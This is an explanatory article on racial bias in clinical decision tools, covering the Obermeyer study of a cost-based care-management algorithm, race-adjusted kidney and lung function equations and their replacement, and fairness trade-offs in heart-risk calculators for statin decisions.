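The best-known study of racial bias in a clinical decision-support tool is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2019. It examined commercial software that helped American health systems choose patients with complex health needs for "high-risk care management" programmes. Enrolled patients got a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their care. Places were expensive, so health systems wanted to give them to the patients who would benefit most. The study found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same priority, even though the tool didn't use race.

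The paper doesn't name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) put its reach at 100 million people. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All of them had insurance. Each year the tool gave every patient a risk score, and the hospital used two cut-offs:

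- Above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified the patient for enrolment.
- Above the 55th percentile, the patient's primary care doctor received background data and a prompt to consider whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The tool used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of health need.

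The score was well calibrated for cost in both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found a large gap between the health records of Black and white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

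Both results can be true because the hospital and other providers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for a white patient and $2,400 for a Black patient, and the cut-off for the programme is a predicted cost of $12,000. If the tool predicts costs perfectly, a white patient reaches the cut-off with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. Making the cost predictions more accurate would not remove this gap, because it comes from the costs themselves.

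The mix of spending also differed. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Poverty makes care harder to use, even for people with insurance, because of transport, childcare or work. Race can also have a direct effect, through discrimination, lower trust or a worse relationship with the doctor. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care recommended to them.

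Several of the usual checks would have missed the problem. The tool didn't use race, so it would have passed a label-swap test. Raw recommendation rates could have misled an auditor into concluding that the tool favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. They were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to reach the automatic cut-off. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and their average costs were only 12% higher.

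### Who got a place

When the study came out, UnitedHealth defended the tool partly by saying that the score was "just one of many data elements" for selecting patients and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. This is reasonable in principle. Even patients above the automatic cut-off, the 97th percentile, weren't guaranteed a place. By definition, 3% of patients score that high, but only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled.

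The enrolment records suggest that doctors changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a simulated race-blind draw, which kept the real enrolment rate at each score but picked at random among patients with the same score. The simulated group was 18.3% Black. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the tool's bias. That may overstate the doctors' effect, because the researchers' own test found that the difference was well within chance (p = 0.83).

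If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, again keeping enrolment rates the same, the Black share of enrolled patients would have risen further, to 26.9%. This simulation ignores practical limits on enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended or whether they lived in a nursing home, so it probably overstates what doctors could have achieved.

### The simulated correction

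The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 17.7% figure describes the real tool, but the 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, and no hospital enrolled such a group as part of the study.

The simulation started with the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it. If the white patient had fewer chronic conditions, the two swapped places. Obermeyer and colleagues repeated this until the next pair were equally sick, so that a Black patient near the cut-off no longer had to be sicker than a white patient to be selected.

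This procedure is a good way to show how large the bias was, but a poor forecast of what a better tool would do. It only replaces white patients with Black patients, whereas a tool that ranked everyone by illness would also replace healthier white patients with sicker white patients who had scored too low. The procedure also uses the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which a real tool would have to predict.

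### Training on a different target

A more realistic estimate comes from three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained themselves. All three used the same method and left out race, differing only in the outcome they predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

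The table shows who would score in the top 3% under each model, and how much of the hospital's total costs and illness those patients accounted for.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
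| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from a starting point of 14.1%. This starting point differs from the commercial tool's 17.7% because the researchers trained their cost model on this hospital's patients, while the commercial tool was trained on national data.

The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for a smaller share of total costs than those chosen by the total-cost model, but for almost as much of the avoidable costs (18.2% compared with 18.7%). A health system that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore lose very little by selecting patients on predicted illness. A model trained directly on avoidable costs would do better on that goal and still select more Black patients than the total-cost model.

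The choice of target changed the racial make-up of the top group far more than it changed any of the usual performance figures. A developer could easily regard that choice as a technical detail, because all three targets are plausible ways to define who needs help and the models' predictions were highly correlated.

The manufacturer also tested a change of target. After the researchers contacted it, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the tool's inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This test also used existing data, and the paper describes a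 better version of the product as a future goal.

### Illness, need and benefit

A count of chronic conditions is itself a rough measure of need. It ignores severity, and if Black patients' conditions more often go undiagnosed, as in the diabetes survey, the count makes them look healthier than they are. Correcting for the missed diagnoses would then make the gap larger.

Obermeyer and colleagues also checked measures of severity that don't rely on diagnoses. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers say the blood pressure difference implies 7.6% higher mortality and the HbA1c difference implies 30% higher mortality. Clinics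 only have these readings for patients they have tested, but that probably doesn't explain a gap in the same direction on all five measures.

A harder objection to answer is that the patients with the greatest need may not be the ones who benefit most. A patient with six advanced diseases may gain less from a nurse's phone calls than a patient with two badly controlled ones. The paper acknowledges that finding the patients who would benefit most is a difficult causal problem, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. The study makes the same assumption and doesn't measure how much the programme helped Black or white patients.

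The study shows that the tool was unfair at ranking patients by need, its stated purpose, but it can't show how much health Black patients lost as a result. If benefit depends only loosely on the number of conditions, 26.7% isn't the right share of Black patients either. But this objection does little to justify total cost as a target. According to the evidence the paper cites, care-management programmes don't lower costs overall. They mainly prevent sudden deterioration that puts patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and home help. Avoidable cost is closer to what the programme can change, and using it also raised the share of Black patients. A more direct solution is to train a tool to recommend the intervention itself, as researchers have since done for care management in Medicaid.

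Critics also asked whether a finding from one hospital applies to the tool in general. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, since good practice is to combine several sources of information. The manufacturer's replication found that the scores were biased in national data as well, which largely settles the question for the scores. The question remains open for enrolment, because another hospital might have used different cut-offs or had doctors who relied less on the score.

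Burghard added that the tool was a rules-based system, not artificial intelligence. The same problem would arise either way, because any method that predicts cost accurately will reproduce a gap in spending. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that the remedy is to model where the data come from. They say a developer who can't observe patients' access to care should at least work out how access might affect costs and how ethnicity might affect access.

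### After the study

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but it didn't address the criticism that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

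In 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, which draws on the public comments the agency then invited, mentions the cost algorithm alongside a kidney equation that adjusted for race. The two need different remedies because developers can remove race from the kidney equation, but the cost algorithm never included it. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* makes the same point about the cost algorithm and recommends examining how each variable in an algorithm relates to the outcome.

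It is less clear how far the industry has moved away from cost as a target. The researchers had hoped that other manufacturers would follow, since cost was the standard choice. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning for purposes such as detecting fraud and deciding whether to approve care in advance. That figure does not show what these systems predict.

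KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode with Obermeyer, discusses the industry's progress since the study. In an earlier episode of the same series, KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* (2026), Optum's chief executive, Patrick Conway, discussed how AI can put patients first when one company both bears the financial risk and builds the AI that decides who gets care. Such a company has a commercial reason to predict cost, regardless of how well cost measures need.

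Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect unfairness. The article gives hospital leaders sample clauses for vendor contracts and a checklist for auditing a tool before they buy it. To catch a problem like this one, a buyer would need to ask what outcome the score predicts and compare the health of patients of different races who have the same score. The hospital in the 2019 study already had the records to do this.

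## Kidney and lung equations that adjusted for race

Unlike the cost algorithm, the standard equations for kidney and lung function used race as an input. Medical societies now recommend versions that don't. The new kidney equation has helped Black patients get transplants. But doctors, employers and insurers use these test results for many decisions, and removing race can help a group in one decision and hurt it in another.

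### How the kidney equation used race

Doctors judge kidney function by how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A healthy young adult usually has an eGFR of 90 or more, and a lower number means worse kidney function.

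People with more muscle produce more creatinine, so the equations use age and sex as rough guides to muscle mass. Researchers added race in 1999. They assumed that Black patients had more muscle and so released more creatinine, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). The evidence included studies with few Black participants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). ConsultantLive reports that the adjustment raised a Black patient's eGFR by about 16% to 18%.

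For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, the widely used 2009 equation was

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

The 2021 equation is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age.

The 2021 equation uses a single curve fitted to everyone, rather than the old curve with the multiplier deleted. This lowers the estimates for Black patients and slightly raises them for everyone else.

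The difference matters most around an eGFR of 20, because in the United States a kidney patient can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20 or below or they start dialysis. The table gives the estimates for a 50-year-old man at two creatinine levels.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation, Black | 2009 equation, not Black | 2021 equation, any race |
|---|---|---|---|
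| 3.7 | 20.8 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 3.5 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.4 |

Under the old equation, a white man with a creatinine of 3.7 could start waiting for a kidney transplant, but a Black man with the same result could not. Under the new equation, both can. At 3.5, only the white man used to qualify and now neither does, so some white patients start waiting a little later.

The old multiplier could cause a much longer delay for a Black patient. An eGFR of 20 with the multiplier was only 17.3 without it, so a Black man whose kidney function was falling by 2 points a year joined the transplant waiting list about 16 months after a white man with identical results. A 2021 study cited in the NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) estimated that removing the adjustment would make 31,000 more Black Americans eligible for transplant evaluation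 and another 300,000 eligible for referral to a kidney specialist.

### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. The ban did not restore the time patients had already lost, so in January 2023 the network gave every kidney programme a year to search its waiting list for Black candidates who should have qualified earlier (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

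According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses American transplant data, a programme must find an old kidney function result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or lower without it. The network then backdates the patient's waiting time to the date of that result. For example, a Black man who had a creatinine of 3.7 in March 2019 and joined the list two years later would gain two years of waiting time.

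The network's own before-and-after figures look encouraging but are hard to interpret. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years on either side of the ban and found that Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. A Black candidate's chance of receiving a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But the chance rose just as much for Asian candidates, who never had the multiplier, from 18.0% to 21.3%, so something else was probably raising transplant rates too. The share of Black candidates who qualified through dialysis also fell from 63% to 52%, and more qualified through a blood test. This shift is more convincing because one would expect it if the new equation was identifying them earlier.

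The evidence for correcting waiting times is better. Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates and compared transplant trends before and after January 2023. By June 2025, programmes had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 candidates, adding a median of 1.7 years, HealthDay (2026) reports. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly. Of the patients with corrected times, 7,484 had received a kidney by the end of the study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

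The rate for other candidates didn't change significantly, but some commentators go a bit too far in taking this as proof that nobody lost out. Donor kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. Transplants were increasing overall during the study, and the harm to any one patient may have been too small to detect.

The correction also missed more than two in three Black candidates. Some had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to find. Others had been tested, but nobody could find the results. Of the 274 Black patients eligible for review at the centre in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, only 109 had waiting time restored, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had already died.

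In Philadelphia, a coalition of health systems convened by the insurer Independence Blue Cross adopted the new equation and moved more than 721 patients onto or up the transplant list. Of those patients, 63 received a kidney in 2023, according to DELCO Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments*.

In 2025 a committee of the transplant network proposed requiring programmes to tell every candidate whether they had found supporting records, and to keep a written procedure for confirming each candidate's race. Although the policy is meant to take race out of the calculation, the multiplier applied only to Black patients, so programmes need to know who is Black to correct the harm it did.

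### Decisions where a lower estimate costs the patient

A patient who needs a transplant benefits from a lower eGFR, but in other decisions a lower eGFR can mean less treatment. The kidneys clear many drugs, so doctors reduce or stop these drugs when kidney function is poor. Prospective kidney donors must show that their own kidneys are healthy, and KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that eGFR affects eligibility for donors as well as recipients.

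The table applies both equations to three 50-year-old Black men. Under American labelling, patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin, a common diabetes drug. Centres set their own donor cut-offs, and the table uses 80 as an example.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation | 2021 equation | Decision | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 20.8 | 19.1 | Transplant waiting time, at 20 or below | Starts waiting |
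| 2.6 | 31.9 | 29.1 | Metformin, at 30 or above | Loses the drug |
| 1.2 | 81.2 | 73.7 | Kidney donation, at 80 or above | Fails the first screen |

Oncologists often calculate the dose of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, as a target exposure multiplied by (filtration rate + 25), so the dose changes with the filtration rate rather than at a single cut-off. With a target of 5, the third man would get 531 mg under the old equation and 493 mg under the new one, or 7% less. The new dose would be too weak for his cancer if his kidneys really filter at 81, while the old dose would expose him to needless side effects if they filter at 74.

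So whether the lower estimate harms him depends on how well his kidneys really work. An equation that overestimates or underestimates kidney function will help a group in some decisions and hurt it in others, whatever multiplier it uses. The best remedy is a more accurate measurement. Transplant centres normally test a prospective donor's kidney function more directly before accepting or refusing them, so the estimate matters mainly at the first screen. Laboratories can also measure cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle mass. That would help other groups whose muscle mass makes the equation inaccurate, including women being scored for liver transplants.

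The 2021 equation has had less effect on drug doses than on transplants, partly because many American pharmacists still use a 1976 formula that never included race. In June 2026 a coalition of pharmacy organisations and the National Kidney Foundation (2026) called for a national move to race-free eGFR in decisions about medicines.

### Separate standards for healthy lungs

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The most commonly used result is FEV1, the volume blown out in the first second. Taller people have bigger lungs, so the software divides the result by a predicted value for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. A patient who blows 2.5 litres when the equation predicts 3.5 has 71% of the predicted value. Doctors may also call a result abnormal if it would fall in the lowest 5% of results from healthy people.

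Until recently the predicted value also depended on race. In the 19th century, the plantation doctor Samuel Cartwright reported that Black people had a 20% "deficiency" in lung capacity and used this to defend slavery. But Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, point out that a 1978 federal standard for cotton workers required a race adjustment to keep employers from turning away Black applicants because of their lung tests. American and European lung societies recommended race-specific equations for patients in 2005, and a set published in 2012, GLI-2012, became the standard.

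A lower predicted value makes the same lung function measurement look healthier. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* applied GLI-2012 to 3,130 Black participants in an American health survey. Their average predicted FEV1 was 3.5 litres with the equation for white people and 3.0 litres with the one for Black people. Using the equation for Black people instead of the one for white people reduced the share classed as impaired from 36.9% to 9.3%.

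In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing these equations with GLI-Global, which gives one predicted value for all races. Its developers weighted the data so that each of four racial groups counted equally. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that the change moves a Black patient's predicted value about 62% of the way to a white patient's, which in this example raises it from 3.0 to roughly 3.3 litres. A result of 2.5 litres then falls from 83% to 76% of the predicted value for a Black patient and rises from 71% to 76% for a white patient.

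The case for this change in medical care is fairly strong. Several studies reviewed by Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that Black and white people who breathe out the same volume of air have about the same risk of death. If so, a Black patient at 83% on the old scale had a higher risk of death than a white patient with the same score, so the score was badly calibrated by race. GLI-Global largely removes this problem.

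### Disability pay, jobs and surgery

Lung results also affect decisions outside the clinic, including disability benefits, insurance premiums and fitness for work. Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, modelled what would happen if every American institution switched to GLI-Global. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Assessing Race-Neutral Tests for Lung Function* gives their estimates of how many people would change category:

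- 12.5 million for lung impairment
- 8.16 million for medical impairment ratings, which help to determine disability compensation
- 2.28 million for eligibility for certain jobs
- 413,000 for military disability compensation

These totals include people who would move in either direction. Diagnoses of non-obstructive impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people, according to epocrates. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

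The exact figures are uncertain, and the Department of Veterans Affairs questioned them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* studied a different group of people and found a much smaller increase, of nearly 40%, in the number of Black people with restricted lungs. But the change is in the same direction, which follows from the arithmetic.

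A lung score that makes a Black person look sicker helps a veteran claiming disability pay but can lead a fire department to reject an applicant. Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) lists disqualification from firefighting among the modeled outcomes. The race-specific equations kept the share of healthy applicants who failed about equal across races, which was the purpose of the 1978 cotton standard. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that when average lung volumes differ, no score can do this and also mean the same thing medically for everyone. An employer could avoid the choice by testing whether applicants can do the job.

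Surgery is a harder case because a sick patient may need a good score to be offered an operation. Before removing part of a lung to treat cancer, surgeons estimate how much lung function will remain. Suppose the Black patient who blows 2.5 litres needs an operation that removes 5 of the lungs' 19 segments. The old equation predicts that 61% of normal function will remain, and the new one predicts 56%. American guidelines let patients go ahead without exercise tests if they are above 60% and another lung measurement is also good. Under the new equation, this patient needs further tests, and a cautious surgeon might offer a smaller operation or none.

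Changing the equation doesn't change a patient's lungs or tumour. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that race adjustment doesn't improve the prediction of complications after surgery, which weakens the case for returning to race-specific equations. But surgeons should check whether their cut-off for operating still makes sense with the new equation. Otherwise, a reform meant to reduce undertreatment could lead to fewer potentially curative operations for Black patients with cancer.

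### The dispute over race as an input

The NYC Health Department, which leads a campaign to remove race from clinical tools, argues that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. A yes-or-no box for "Black" groups together people with very different ancestry, and there is no good way to fill it in for patients of mixed race. Adjusting for race can also make the effects of racism look biologically normal. If polluted air and poor housing have damaged the lungs of many Black Americans, a lower standard for Black patients can classify damaged lungs as healthy.

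The 2007 version of a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Latina women. Even if the predictions matched past births, those births partly reflected how hospitals had treated these women. In a survey, about one in five nurse-midwives said the calculator was used to discourage or stop patients from trying for a vaginal birth. In 2021 the developers removed race and ethnicity from the calculator and added a history of high blood pressure.

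People who want to keep race in some tools mostly worry that removing it can make predictions worse for the patients the change is meant to help; they mostly don't defend it as biology. The diabetes model, for example, underestimated the risk of Asian patients when it ignored race. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, two professional societies have kept race in their calculators for thoracic surgery and bone fractures because of this concern about predictions.

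Including race in a model can also compensate for poor records. Suppose 20% of people have a family history of a cancer, which raises their risk of it from 2% to 8%. If doctors record every such history for white patients but only half for Black patients, "no family history" means a 2% risk for a white patient and 2.7% for a Black patient. A model can learn this difference if it has access to race. Otherwise, it would treat the two records as equivalent and underestimate the Black patient's risk. Improving the records would be a better solution, but it may take years.

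Removing race can also affect how officials compare care providers. Medicare stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity in July 2025. Without race in its mortality calculations, thousands of dialysis centres could look better or worse with no change in their care, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026).

Equations that leave out race also rest on assumptions about it. Using GLI-Global amounts to assuming that social and environmental harm explains 62% of the lung-function gap between Black and white Americans, and 39% of the gap for Asian Americans. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compare these figures with estimates of 26% and 7% from earlier research by Adibi and others. That research may have missed harms that are hard to measure, so the true shares could be higher. But GLI-Global's developers arrived at their figures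 by weighting four groups equally, without using evidence about what causes the gaps.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a lung equation, though both sides of the argument have cited it. Diao and colleagues found that the old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital use and death about equally well. Adibi and Sadatsafavi then tried an absurd equation that gave everyone the same predicted FEV1, whatever their age or height. It was much better at predicting death within ten years, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for GLI-2012. This is probably because lung volume falls with age, so an equation that ignores age gives older people worse scores, and older people die sooner.

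The public seems less opposed to race as an input than many doctors are. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a clinical calculator, and only 13% said it should never be used in clinical decisions. Fewer (47%) were comfortable with postcodes, which some developers use instead. In another survey, of 66 American lung specialists, 64% preferred the race-averaged equations and 9% the race-specific ones. These results don't show whether an equation is fair, but they are evidence against assuming that patients would trust a tool more without race.

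The case for removing race from an equation is strongest where race stood in for something doctors could measure directly, as it did for muscle mass in kidney equations, and where the adjustment delayed care. The case is weaker where race adds information that nothing else in the record supplies. A general rule for or against removal is therefore hard to defend. Developers have to compare the equation with and without race for each decision that uses the result, including decisions outside medicine.

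### How far removal has gone

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, finds that more and more specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that adjust for race. By May 2026, societies had revised the equations for kidney function, lung function, vaginal birth after caesarean and heart risk. But The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) counts 42 risk calculators that still use race or ethnicity, along with 15 medications and five laboratory results.

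The Philadelphia coalition is targeting 15 tools. Its members have changed four of them, those for kidneys, lungs, vaginal birth and anaemia in pregnancy. The other 11 include calculators for bone fractures and chest surgery, the two areas where professional societies have refused to stop using race.

Health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). The Digital Medicine Society reports that changing a lung test can require new hardware or software, and that five of the eight New York institutions that chose to work on it were still planning in 2024. The California Health Care Foundation blames divided responsibility. Clinicians, software vendors, medical societies and insurers each control part of a tool, so any of them can wait for the others.

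Knowledge of the effects is equally uneven. For kidneys, researchers have counted patients who received transplants. For lungs, most of the national figures are still projections, and nobody has organised a correction like the one made to kidney patients' waiting times. According to Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group, Khazanchi and three co-authors have called for such a correction for people whose disability or workers' compensation ratings were too low. For vaginal birth, the New York hospitals that set out to replace the calculator found that their staff hardly used it. Race still often influenced how clinicians advised women about their options.

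## Heart-risk calculators and statin recommendations

Doctors often offer statins to people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. In the United States, the decision depends largely on a calculator that estimates their ten-year risk of either from factors such as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. The standard calculator also used race until March 2026, when a new guideline changed both the calculator and the risk cut-offs for statins.

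### From a ten-year risk to a statin

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaces the 2018 cholesterol guideline and uses a calculator called PREVENT-ASCVD. "ASCVD" stands for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which here means a heart attack or stroke. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* sets out the advice for adults aged 30 to 79 who don't yet have the disease and whose LDL ("bad") cholesterol is between 70 and 189 mg/dL.

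| Ten-year risk | Advice |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Healthy habits. A statin is reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if LDL is 160 or more, or if the 30-year risk is 10% or more |
| 3% to under 5% | Consider a statin after a discussion |
| 5% to under 10% | Start a statin |
| 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

Some people qualify for a statin whatever their score, including those with an LDL of 190 mg/dL or more and most people over 40 with diabetes. In uncertain cases, the doctor can consider facts the calculator leaves out, such as family history or pre-eclampsia, or order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries.

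The 2018 guideline used an older calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations. It recommended a statin from a risk of 7.5% and allowed one from 5%. The new cut-offs of 5% and 3% are less generous than they look because PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* gives these lower estimates as one reason for the change. Another is that statins did more good than harm in trials among people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more.

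### How a calculation error moves the threshold

Suppose a tool recommends a statin to anyone whose calculated risk is at least 7.5%, but the calculator reports twice the true risk for everyone in one group. Members of that group would get the recommendation once their true risk reached 3.75%, even though the same cut-off applies to everyone. If the calculator instead reported half their true risk, they would need a true risk of 15% to qualify.

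Pfohl and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a moderate statin dose prevents about 27.5% of heart attacks and strokes. If 7.5% is the right risk threshold for treatment, the drug's side effects and burdens must do as much harm as 2.1 heart attacks or strokes per 100 people treated (27.5% of 7.5). For someone with a true risk of 3.75%, the drug prevents only 1.0 event per 100, so treatment leaves them about 1 percentage point worse off. If the calculator estimates a group's risk at half its true level, someone in that group with a true risk of 14% falls below the threshold and misses a drug that would leave them 1.8 percentage points better off.

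Far from the cut-off, the same error does not change the recommendation. A person whose true risk is 30% gets a statin whether the calculator estimates it at 15% or 60%. A developer who wants fair recommendations should therefore check calibration at the cut-off, because average calibration across all scores can look fine even when calibration there is poor.

### Recalibration or equal error rates

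In 2022 a team at Stanford University compared two ways of making a heart-risk calculator fairer. The team combined data from six American cohorts, including the Framingham Offspring and Jackson Heart studies, covering 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no heart disease and took no statin at the start. It compared Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. The old calculator generally treated everyone who was not Black as white.

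The researchers first trained an ordinary model that included race and sex, then made two alternatives. For the first, they recalibrated the ordinary model's scores separately for each group to match the group's observed event rates. For the second, they trained a model with a penalty for differences between groups in false-positive or false-negative rates at the cut-offs then in use, 7.5% for a statin and 20% for a high-intensity statin.

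For each model, the team estimated how many people with a score exactly at the cut-off later had a heart attack or stroke. The table converts the team's results for the whole population into the actual risk at each score.

| Model | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Real risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

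Doctors who followed the third model would start statins in people whose real risk was only 4.2%, and would not prescribe the high-intensity dose until the risk reached about 44%. Under the guideline, they would start statins at a higher risk than that and the high-intensity dose at a lower one.

As with diabetes screening, an accurate model has a lower false-negative rate and a higher false-positive rate in a group where the disease is more common. To make the rates match, training has to weaken the link between score and risk. Pfohl and colleagues saw this in a later experiment, where a strong penalty pushed everyone's score towards the average, so that low-risk people scored too high and high-risk people too low.

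An auditor could easily have preferred the third model, because it reduced the spread in false-positive rates between the groups at the 7.5% threshold from 0.094 to 0.054 and hardly changed the AUC, which went from 0.827 to 0.822. Recalibration worsened one of the usual fairness measures, raising the spread in false-negative rates at the same threshold from 0.020 to 0.038.

Recalibration wasn't a complete success either. Among Black men, a score of 20% corresponded to a real risk of 16.7% before recalibration and 27.1% after, so the scores went from overestimating risk to underestimating it by more. The team had only 2,562 people to recalibrate the scores for all four groups, and few of them were at high risk. A hospital that recalibrates for a small group could easily make its scores less accurate. The study also measured calibration, not what doctors did, so its conclusion about inappropriate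 treatment assumes that the guideline's cut-offs were right for every group.

Pfohl and colleagues tested more methods on a much larger dataset, the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. Besides penalising unequal error rates, they trained a separate model for each group, penalised differences in accuracy between groups, and trained models to perform as well as possible for the group with the worst results. They measured net benefit by race, sex and existing illnesses such as diabetes and kidney disease.

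Small penalties for unequal error rates did little harm. They slightly improved calibration because the ordinary model had overestimated everyone's risk. Large penalties clearly reduced the benefit for every racial group. Adjusting each group's cut-off to correct for the distorted scores restored most of the lost benefit, but the groups' error rates then differed at least as much as under ordinary training, which defeats the purpose of the penalty. After the same correction, none of the other methods beat ordinary training for any group.

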